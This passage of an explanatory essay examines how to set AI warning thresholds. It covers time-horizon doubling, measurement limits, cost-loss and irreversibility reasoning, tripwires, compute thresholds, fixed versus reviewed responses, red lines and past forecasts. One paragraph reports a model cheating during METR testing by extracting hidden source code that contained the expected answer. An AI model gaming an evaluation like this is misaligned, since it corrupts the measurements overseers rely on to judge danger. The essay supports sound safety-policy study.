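
W = D / 2^((L + G)/d)

With three months between tests, the 49-hour threshold falls to about 36 hours, the 20-hour threshold to 12 hours, and the 9-hour threshold to about 4.5 hours.

G should include the time it takes to get a result. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, sometimes publishes much later, and doesn't measure every model. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured time horizon, so anyone relying on the tracker could miss the model that crossed the threshold.

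Progress also comes in jumps, because developers release one model at a time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If a new model's estimate is double the warning threshold, the threshold gives one doubling time less warning than expected.

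### How fast do time horizons double?

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was still 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but it was shorter for newer models, at 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023.

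Changing the tasks also changed the estimated doubling time since 2024, which was 109 days with the old set. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks that the new set is better overall but that its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In the 160-hour example, the revision would move the threshold for a year's warning from about 16 hours to about 9, with no change in the models themselves.

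Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly close to 4 months. Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. The Indian Express reported three to four months in April 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post published after the January update, gave about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year.

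*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. When the reanalysis allowed for errors in those times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and growth look slower than it is.

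Even a reliable estimate of past growth may not hold for the future. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible curves to earlier data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was one trend for ordinary models and another, two to three times faster, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

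The fourth measure, from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, didn't accelerate at all. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for those conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Either way, a developer can't apply one indicator's doubling time to another. This matters most for dangers that involve physical work. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

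Growth could plausibly slow down. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but can't keep doing so once it is a large part. The post therefore forecast a return to 7-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. One reader commented that 80% horizons already seemed to have returned to their earlier growth rate after OpenAI's o3, while 50% horizons had not.

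Fithian gives another reason to be cautious about the fast estimates. If raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is unusually easy, models since GPT-4 have improved faster because of it, and a trend fitted to them may be too steep for longer tasks.

Growth could also speed up if AI makes AI research faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor just after a warning, a planned 12 months of lead time would shrink to about 6.

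A single doubling time is therefore a poor basis for a threshold. A developer would do better to calculate the threshold for the shortest doubling time it considers plausible and then consider the consequences of being wrong. In the table, a 9-hour threshold gives 29 months of warning if growth is slow. That is 17 months more than necessary, and people may have to pay for safeguards throughout.

### Can anyone read the indicator?

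A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has reached it. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. All three warning thresholds in the example lie inside that interval, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached any of them. If time horizons double every 4 months, going from 8.5 to 55 hours takes nearly 11 months, which is almost the whole response time.

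METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could have reliably determined whether a model had reached a threshold of 20 or 49 hours, however carefully a developer had calculated it.

This ceiling exists because METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, which left little to mark the upper limit of its ability. The interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned people to take the noise in such estimates seriously. The long tasks also have the weakest data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, with the rest estimated.

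Adding long tasks helps for a while. METR's January update lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) soon described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. The longer tasks that METR added in November should raise the limit on the time horizons it can measure. If time horizons keep doubling every 4 months, though, a limit ten times as high would last only about 13 months longer.

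Errors can make the estimates too high or too low. METR thinks that correcting for uncertainty about human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30 percent, though it can't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent. At a 4-month doubling time, a 30 percent reduction equals about two months of growth, so the warning would come about two months early. In the other direction, ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A larger systematic error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

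People choose the danger threshold by judging what a model could do in the world, so measured time horizons need to match real-world ability. An error that affects every model equally would be harmless only if people set both the warning and danger thresholds on the same faulty scale. A developer worried that its tests understate time horizons by a factor of 2.3 would lower a 20-hour threshold to about 9 hours. Models would then reach the threshold 1.2 doubling times earlier, or nearly five months at the 4-month rate.

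Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon is higher if such runs count as successes than if they count as failures. People have to choose the scoring rule before the test, because afterwards a developer close to a threshold has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

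One way to avoid the ceiling is to state the threshold at 80% success instead of 50%. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. If that ratio held, the 49-hour threshold would become about 12 hours, inside the range that METR considered reliable. However, METR found that some changes to its statistical method moved 80% horizons more than 50% horizons, so an 80% threshold would be somewhat less stable.

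METR has also tried to measure the danger more directly. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to help judge whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. But five tasks don't produce a scale with a doubling time, so the formula can't be used to calculate how much warning a given result provides.

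### When is a warning worth acting on?

Each allowance for fast growth, infrequent tests or measurement error lowers the warning threshold and adds false alarms. The cost-loss rule is a way to decide how many false alarms to accept. Thompson and Brier set it out for weather forecasts in *The Economic Utility of Weather Forecasts* (1955), and it suits decisions such as whether to protect an orchard from a possible frost.

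The precaution costs C whether or not the harm would have come. If the harm would have come, the precaution prevents a loss of S. When the probability of harm is p, the precaution saves p × S on average, so it is worth taking when p × S is greater than C, or

p > C / S

Suppose, again with invented figures, that preparing safeguards costs $50 million, including the cost of any delay, and would prevent $5 billion of harm. C/S is then 1 percent. If a warning means a 5 percent chance of harm, acting on it costs $50 million and prevents $250 million of harm on average. But 19 out of 20 such warnings would be false alarms, so a long run of false alarms doesn't prove that the threshold is too low. If the safeguards would prevent only $500 million of harm, C/S rises to 10 percent, and the same warning isn't worth acting on.

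Warning time matters because late safeguards prevent less harm. If the developer starts too late and the safeguards stop only half of the $5 billion loss, the chance of harm must be at least 2 percent to justify the same spending. A later warning is more likely to be correct because the model is closer to being dangerous, but it leaves less time to prevent the harm.

The rule depends on several assumptions, and most of them hold less well for AI. It requires someone to know p. A weather forecaster can check thousands of forecasts against what happened, but nobody has a record like that for a catastrophe that has never occurred. The rule also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $50 million. People who couldn't recover from the larger loss should act at a lower probability than the rule sets.

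The rule works as written if the same party bears both the cost and the loss. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the $5 billion loss would calculate a ratio of 10 percent and ignore the 5 percent warning, even though the public would want it to act. This is a good argument for having someone else set the threshold, or for making the company liable for more of the harm.

### Choices that can't be undone

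The cost-loss rule also treats the decision as one to make now, on the information available now. People can often wait and learn more, and waiting is worth more when one of the options is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They found that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, because they ignore the value of being able to decide later with better information.

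Publishing a model's weights is a good example, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publication brings $100 million of benefit in each of two years, and a 10 percent chance of $1.5 billion of harm in the second year. Publishing now is worth $50 million on average ($200 million minus $150 million), which is better than never publishing.

Now suppose a year of testing would show whether the weights are dangerous. A developer who waits gives up the first year's $100 million but has a 90 percent chance of finding the weights safe and collecting the second year's $100 million, so waiting is worth $90 million on average. That makes waiting better than publishing now, even though publishing now looked worthwhile. If the developer could recall the weights after a bad result, publishing at once would be worth $190 million and waiting would be a mistake.

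The result favours waiting only if people learn something in the meantime. Without the tests, the developer would face the same 10 percent risk a year later with only one year of benefit left, so it would never publish, and waiting would be worth nothing. Arrow, Fisher and Henry therefore give some support only to a delay that people use for testing or building safeguards.

Precautions can be irreversible too. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) makes this point about environmental policy. Money spent on pollution controls can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait before requiring them, while lasting damage to the environment is a reason to act early. Either reason can outweigh the other. An AI developer likewise can't get back a year of lost sales or money spent on safeguards that turned out to be unsuitable, and governments may find it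 hard to repeal a restriction after the reason for it has gone.

Delay harms other people too. Patients and researchers can't use a helpful model while its developer holds it back, and a less careful competitor may release a similar one in the meantime. C should also include the damage a false alarm does to later, necessary warnings. These harms are reasons to avoid the lowest possible threshold, particularly when crossing it stops a release.

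Giving each safeguard its own warning threshold can reduce the conflict, since the formula gives a different threshold for each response time. In the 160-hour example with 4-month doublings, work that takes a year has to start when the time horizon reaches about 20 hours, but a measure that takes three months can wait until about 95 hours. If the slow work is mostly research and planning, a false alarm at 20 hours does fairly little harm. The developer can leave the more burdensome restrictions until the evidence is stronger, if someone has by then worked out how to measure a 95-hour time horizon.

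## How are indicators chosen and thresholds written?

Someone has to choose what to measure and what level counts as dangerous before anyone can calculate how early a warning must come. Some researchers start from a map of which capabilities depend on which. Most companies start from a particular harm and work backwards, while lawmakers have often preferred to measure the computing power used in training. They all also have to decide whether reaching the threshold triggers a fixed response or only a new review of the evidence, and people disagree sharply about this.

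### Mapping which milestones come first

Etzioni picked his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to find them. They reason that capabilities build on one another, so a capability that many others depend on should give early notice of the rest. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose the event that people want warning of, and ask experts what stands in its way. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone for AI to reach.
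2. Have the experts draw a causal graph. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. The experts argue about the arrows and vote if they can't agree.
3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the way to an important later milestone. These are the canaries.

One of the two illustrations in "Artificial Canaries", by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, concerns AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They based the milestones on Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science and neuroscience, but judged for themselves which milestones depend on others. They supposed, for example, that a system must handle abstract concepts before it can account for things it can't observe, and must do that before it can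 reason about causes.

The graph yielded three candidate canaries. The first was the ability to break an input into parts and track the role each part plays, as a reader does to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The second was flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned earlier. The third was the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

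The first of these canaries shows how hard the method is to apply. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that it underpins grammar and mathematical reasoning, and language models now write grammatical prose and solve difficult mathematics problems. Either AI reached the canary without anyone announcing it, or models took a route that wasn't on the map. It's hard to tell which, because the canary had no test attached. Cremer and Whittlestone called their map "far from definitive" and wanted a diverse group of experts to draw the real one, so this doesn't refute their method. But those experts would also have to guess at the arrows, and they would need to attach a test to each canary.

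The arrows also don't show how much time each step might take. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that very rapid progress might follow some canaries, and suggest that later work add estimates of time. Without those estimates, people can use a graph to decide what to watch but not to predict how much warning they will get.

They would rather have too many canaries than too few, which is reasonable if the response is only to watch more closely or to hold the public discussions they hope canaries will prompt. That preference would be a bad rule for a canary that stops a product release. They also admit that a good map of what enables progress in AI would help people who want to speed it up.

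### Working backwards from harm

An if-then commitment needs a more exact trigger than "flexible memory", because a company may have to delay a product when a model reaches it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that might deserve one:

- advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
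- helping a moderately resourced state program to build far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable flaws in software
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it.

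He chose them by asking whether the capability could plausibly lead to harm, whether it might arrive fairly soon, and whether someone could design a test for it. He also looked for at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult, because a developer doesn't need a commitment to take a cheap, quick measure that would remove a risk.

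These criteria exclude many risks, because Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangers that people might not be able to learn from in time. A model might be very useful for fraud, for instance, but early cases would probably lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses became enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for learning from observed harm makes sense in that case.

The tripwire for software flaws, for example, concerns the threat that attackers will find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied largely on two techniques for breaking into computers, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Karnofsky thinks that if techniques like these became far more common and defenders couldn't keep up, the damage might reach tens of billions of dollars a year.

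The capability is therefore AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of new, high-value flaws or ways to exploit them. Whoever adopts the tripwire has to define "dramatically" with a number that fits the risk they are willing to take.

To test for the capability, a developer could give expert flaw-hunters early access to the model, teach them to use it well, and see whether they find far more flaws than before. Karnofsky calls this a "limit eval", meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. It is slow and expensive, so the developer would also design cheaper tests that a model would have to pass first. For example, the developer could ask the model to find flaws that people have already found and fixed in old software. A model that can't do this is unlikely to help experts find new ones.

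The warning threshold is the point where models start to pass the cheap test. The developer then has a reason to prepare the expensive test and start work on the safeguards. Karnofsky argues that if the model also does well on the expensive test, the developer should assume it may well have the dangerous capability, because there is no harder practical test that could show otherwise.

The response uses the same safeguards as the weapons example, though the developer may have to protect the weights against state-backed thieves. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch their own flaws, so the developer might also study whether the model helps attackers or defenders more before releasing it widely. Karnofsky considers the argument for both of his hacking tripwires weaker than for some of the others.

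For persuasion, it isn't clear whether a developer should restrict access to a highly persuasive model or widen it. If the developer forbade customers to use the model in election campaigns, only people willing to break the rules or steal the model would have its help. Karnofsky suggests that the best response in some cases might be to let everyone use it. A developer can therefore promise in advance to carry out a serious review, but it can't sensibly promise a particular safeguard.

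Karnofsky described other limits of if-then commitments in his earlier essay on them. The commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, and voluntary ones probably won't stop companies from racing towards a large commercial opportunity. Companies may also add an escape clause that releases them if a less careful competitor is close to building a more capable model. They reasonably worry that a careful developer would otherwise lose, but in a close race every developer may believe that the clause applies to it.

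He also points out, in the commitments' favour, that preparation can be useful even if people don't foresee the right danger. Protecting a model's weights, for instance, helps against nearly every threat on his list and probably against some that nobody has thought of.

### Early warning evaluations

Google DeepMind's policy includes the less resource-intensive kind of test, which it calls "early warning evaluations". Each is a set of tasks, and the alert threshold is the pass mark. The amount of warning this gives depends on how often the company tests. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training on a finished model. In February 2025, it dropped both figures from the framework and committed to testing regularly. Without a stated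 interval, outsiders can't work out how large the safety margin needs to be, though a fixed schedule might well have become too slow.

The 2024 framework also covered the case where a model reached an alert threshold before the safeguards were ready. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, the company committed either to pause or to add protections, which could include "more precise early warning evaluations". It could therefore respond to an alert by running a better test. This is sensible up to a point, because tests that are easy to run are meant to trigger early, and some models have since reached alert thresholds while the company judged them to be below the critical level. But a company could keep designing new tests to delay a response. A limit eval would prevent this, because once a model has passed the hardest practical test, the company has no more precise one to run.

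### Counting training compute

All these methods require someone to test a model and interpret the result. Regulators have often preferred training compute because a developer can work it out on paper. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

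Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Meta could have calculated this before training began. Because developers can make this calculation in advance, the Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

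Compute is a much less reliable guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 90.2 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 73.8 percent for Llama, which is above the threshold.

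A fixed threshold for training compute becomes less accurate as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, developers could match a model that once took 10^25 operations with about 1.6 × 10^23. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss the new model and still catch large models that had become ordinary. Training compute also excludes the compute a reasoning model uses while answering, which can greatly affect the result.

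The EU has partly allowed for these problems. A developer whose model is over the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute only as a first filter for finding models that regulators should examine more closely. This seems the right use for it. Compute would be a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

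For models that pass the filter, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) uses tiers of risk based on capabilities. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require.

Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions. A developer needs this forecast to work out its warning time, and having it in writing lets regulators check later whether the developer was too relaxed. But developers choose their own tiers and don't have to publish their whole frameworks, so the public may be unable to make the same check.

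### The argument for fixed responses

The simplest argument for tying a response to a threshold is that people find it easier to agree on the response before they know who will be worse off. By the time a model produces a worrying test result, its developer has customers waiting and competitors close behind.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people cooperate better when they know exactly where a danger lies. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The students could announce what they planned to buy, but they didn't have to follow through.

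When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Ten more groups knew the threshold but not the exact size of the loss, and all ten reached it. But when students knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, they proposed on average that their group buy 166 chips, and the groups bought an average of 77. All 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold ended in catastrophe.

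Suppose the threshold is 150 and every other student buys 15 chips. A student who buys none saves €6 but loses €15, so it pays to cooperate. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents, and earns the student another 5 cents. The student would pay €1 for that chip and get back 20 cents, even though the group as a whole would gain €2.

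By the same reasoning, cooperating should be worthwhile only if the range of uncertainty is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss.

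A warning partway through about where a threshold lies can help, but it has to be precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed money over ten rounds towards a threshold that might be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Groups that got no warning contributed $101 on average, compared with $109 after the vague warning and $124 after the precise one. Even $124 would leave a group with about a one in three chance of falling short.

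These experiments support fixed thresholds less directly than they seem to. The students who cooperated knew where the danger began. For AI, nobody knows where it begins or how likely the different possibilities are. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did particularly badly when they didn't know the probabilities either. Developers can agree to act at a 20-hour time horizon, but they would all know that going slightly past it wouldn't cause a disaster. Climate negotiators had much the same problem. Governments agreed in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C, then pledged cuts that Barrett and Dannenberg considered almost certain to miss the target.

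AI also differs from the game in that contributions don't simply add up. One careless developer could build a dangerous model no matter how much the others had done to prevent it.

Still, an agreed threshold can work if people have a reason besides fear of the danger to keep to it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. An intermediate target may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups that had to reach a halfway target became modestly more likely to reach the final one. A warning threshold with a penalty attached would combine the two ideas, but none of these experiments tested it.

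### The argument for continuing assessment

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise against treating indicators as tripwires. (They disclose that language models did the primary drafting and that researchers directed, checked and revised the text.) They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think people struggle to specify the right threshold in advance, argue about its significance once AI reaches it, and can't foresee the circumstances in which they will have to respond.

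They would instead have governments track several indicators together, including the share of AI research that AI can do and how well it performs on tasks that matter for national security. The purpose is ongoing assessment, not "pre-committing to specific responses".

A supporter of tripwires can fairly answer that the exams and benchmarks were never tripwires. Nobody had promised to act when AI passed the bar exam, for example, so the lack of a response is not surprising. These cases may even support fixing responses in advance, since people who waited to judge each milestone when it arrived ended up doing little.

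Sarma and colleagues' best reply is that a response fixed in advance can be wrong. For example, Karnofsky can't say beforehand whether a developer whose model reaches his persuasion tripwire should restrict the model or open it up. Sarma and colleagues also warn that premature rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may prevent useful research, a loss nobody can count. A government that commits to a bad rule may keep it for years.

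A fixed response also gives developers a reason to distort the measurement. Sarma and colleagues recount how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model to a public ranking, where a high score was good publicity. If a high score would delay a release, a company would instead be tempted to test its model half-heartedly. This is a strong reason to have outsiders run the tests, but it doesn't favour continuing assessment over tripwires, because a developer can distort evidence for an assessment just as easily.

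The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sarma and colleagues resist deciding now exactly what a government must do later, but they recommend "explicit triggers for reassessment", such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They also accept that security measures should respond to what a model has been shown to do before its release.

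That resistance is reasonable when the right response is unclear, but less so for a measure like protecting a model's weights, which takes a long time and helps against many dangers. A developer can commit to that in advance with little risk of regret. For persuasion, it could commit to a review, as long as it also names who will carry it out, sets a deadline, and says what happens to the model in the meantime. Without those details, the developer can put off the review as easily as any other response.

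### Red lines

A red line is stricter than a tripwire or a review because it marks something that nobody may do at all. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on such prohibitions, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations supported it at launch.

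The call left governments to choose the lines, but its organizers offered examples. Some are uses of AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons, which governments could ban without measuring any model's ability. Others are abilities of the systems, such as copying themselves without human approval. Banning an ability requires a danger threshold, a warning threshold below it, and a test, because a developer that discovers the ability only in a finished model has already crossed the line.

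In the week of the call's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. By early October 2026, governments had announced no agreement of the kind the call asked for, and they will very likely miss its deadline. Even the Montreal Protocol, which countries negotiated unusually quickly, took more than 15 months after adoption to come into force.

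## Which AI milestones arrived earlier than forecast?

People who set a warning threshold have to guess when models will reach it and how long after that the danger will come. Forecasts recorded before the outcome was known show how accurate such guesses have been. AI has often reached milestones years earlier than forecasters expected, though other forecasts have been close or too early.

Karnofsky (2025) argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits. Until about a decade ago, it was easy to name simple things that people could do and AI couldn't. In a 2010 image-recognition contest, the best program mislabelled 28.2 percent of the pictures, while the better of two human annotators mislabelled 5.1 percent. Five years later, the best program beat that annotator. Programs took longer to match people at transcribing a set of phone calls, doing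 so only in 2017, 17 years after researchers introduced the test. Karnofsky thinks the lack of stable limits makes regulation difficult, because risks that nobody can observe today might matter soon, and understanding them rigorously before acting could take too long.

His examples show that AI's limits kept disappearing, but not that they disappeared sooner than people expected. If a test lasted 17 years before AI passed it, the result may not have surprised anyone. Dated forecasts are better evidence of early arrival because they record when people expected each milestone.

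### From Go to mathematics tests

In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at the board game Go. Programs had improved a lot by 2014, when Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best, how long it would take a computer to win without a handicap. He guessed "maybe ten years" but added that he didn't like making predictions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016, about eight years before Coulom's date.

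*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey led by Katja Grace, combined the forecasts of many experts. Together they gave AI an even chance of being able to write a high-school essay that would earn a high grade by 2026. GPT-4 could plausibly do that in March 2023, about three years early. The paper gives some reasons to trust experts, such as that long-term progress in computer hardware and solar energy has been regular, and that averaging many forecasts usually beats picking one at random. But it also cites a study of politics in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

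In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests, and the best score at the time was 6.9 percent. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to graduate level.

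The forecasters expected 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 percent on June 30, 2022, almost matching the 2025 forecast three years early. On MMLU, they expected 57.1 percent in the first year, and the best model scored 67.5 percent. Both results were outside the range the forecasters had considered 90 percent likely. Progress on a video benchmark also slightly beat the forecast, but progress on resisting doctored images fell short.

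The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which faced no such limit. Minerva's MATH score in 2022 was already at around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

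Forecasts for the second year were better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* compares several of them with the results for June 2023, which were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Steinhardt had registered his forecasts a year before, and both results were near the middle of his range. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were slightly better than his. The middle estimate from Hypermind's forecasters was only 72.5 percent for MMLU, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2.

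In the first year, Steinhardt thought experts would do even worse than the paid forecasters, based on informal conversations. But when experts made formal predictions with a little money at stake, they did fairly well. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking which kinds of forecaster are accurate on AI questions six to 24 months ahead, and using that record to decide how much weight to give their longer-range forecasts. That seems right, because a developer who needs a forecast for a threshold can choose whom to ask.

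The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of very accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. By 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the institute published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

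Experts had given a 21.4 percent chance that models would score as high as they did on MATH, 25 percent on MMLU, and 43.5 percent on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. An outcome with a 43.5 percent chance is not very surprising, but the superforecasters' estimates were clearly too low. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all three tests, so these results shouldn't be counted as three separate mistakes.

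The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The institute also found no relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so being right about the MATH benchmark doesn't make someone's forecasts of catastrophe more reliable.

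### The mathematical olympiad

Participants in the tournament also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of this happening as early as it did, and experts gave 8.6 percent.

During a dispute over whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky each forecast the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano recorded both forecasts in February 2022, in a text that Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* quotes.

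Just before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI had achieved a gold-medal score. Google DeepMind and OpenAI then announced gold-medal scores. Each company's model solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, for 35 points out of 42.

Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had thought their two views equally likely would now have reason to give Yudkowsky's a probability of about two thirds. That is fairly weak evidence, and neither of them had thought a gold medal likely. Progress was also smoother than the odds suggest. Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold in 2024, though they needed up to three days for a problem.

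### Dangerous capabilities

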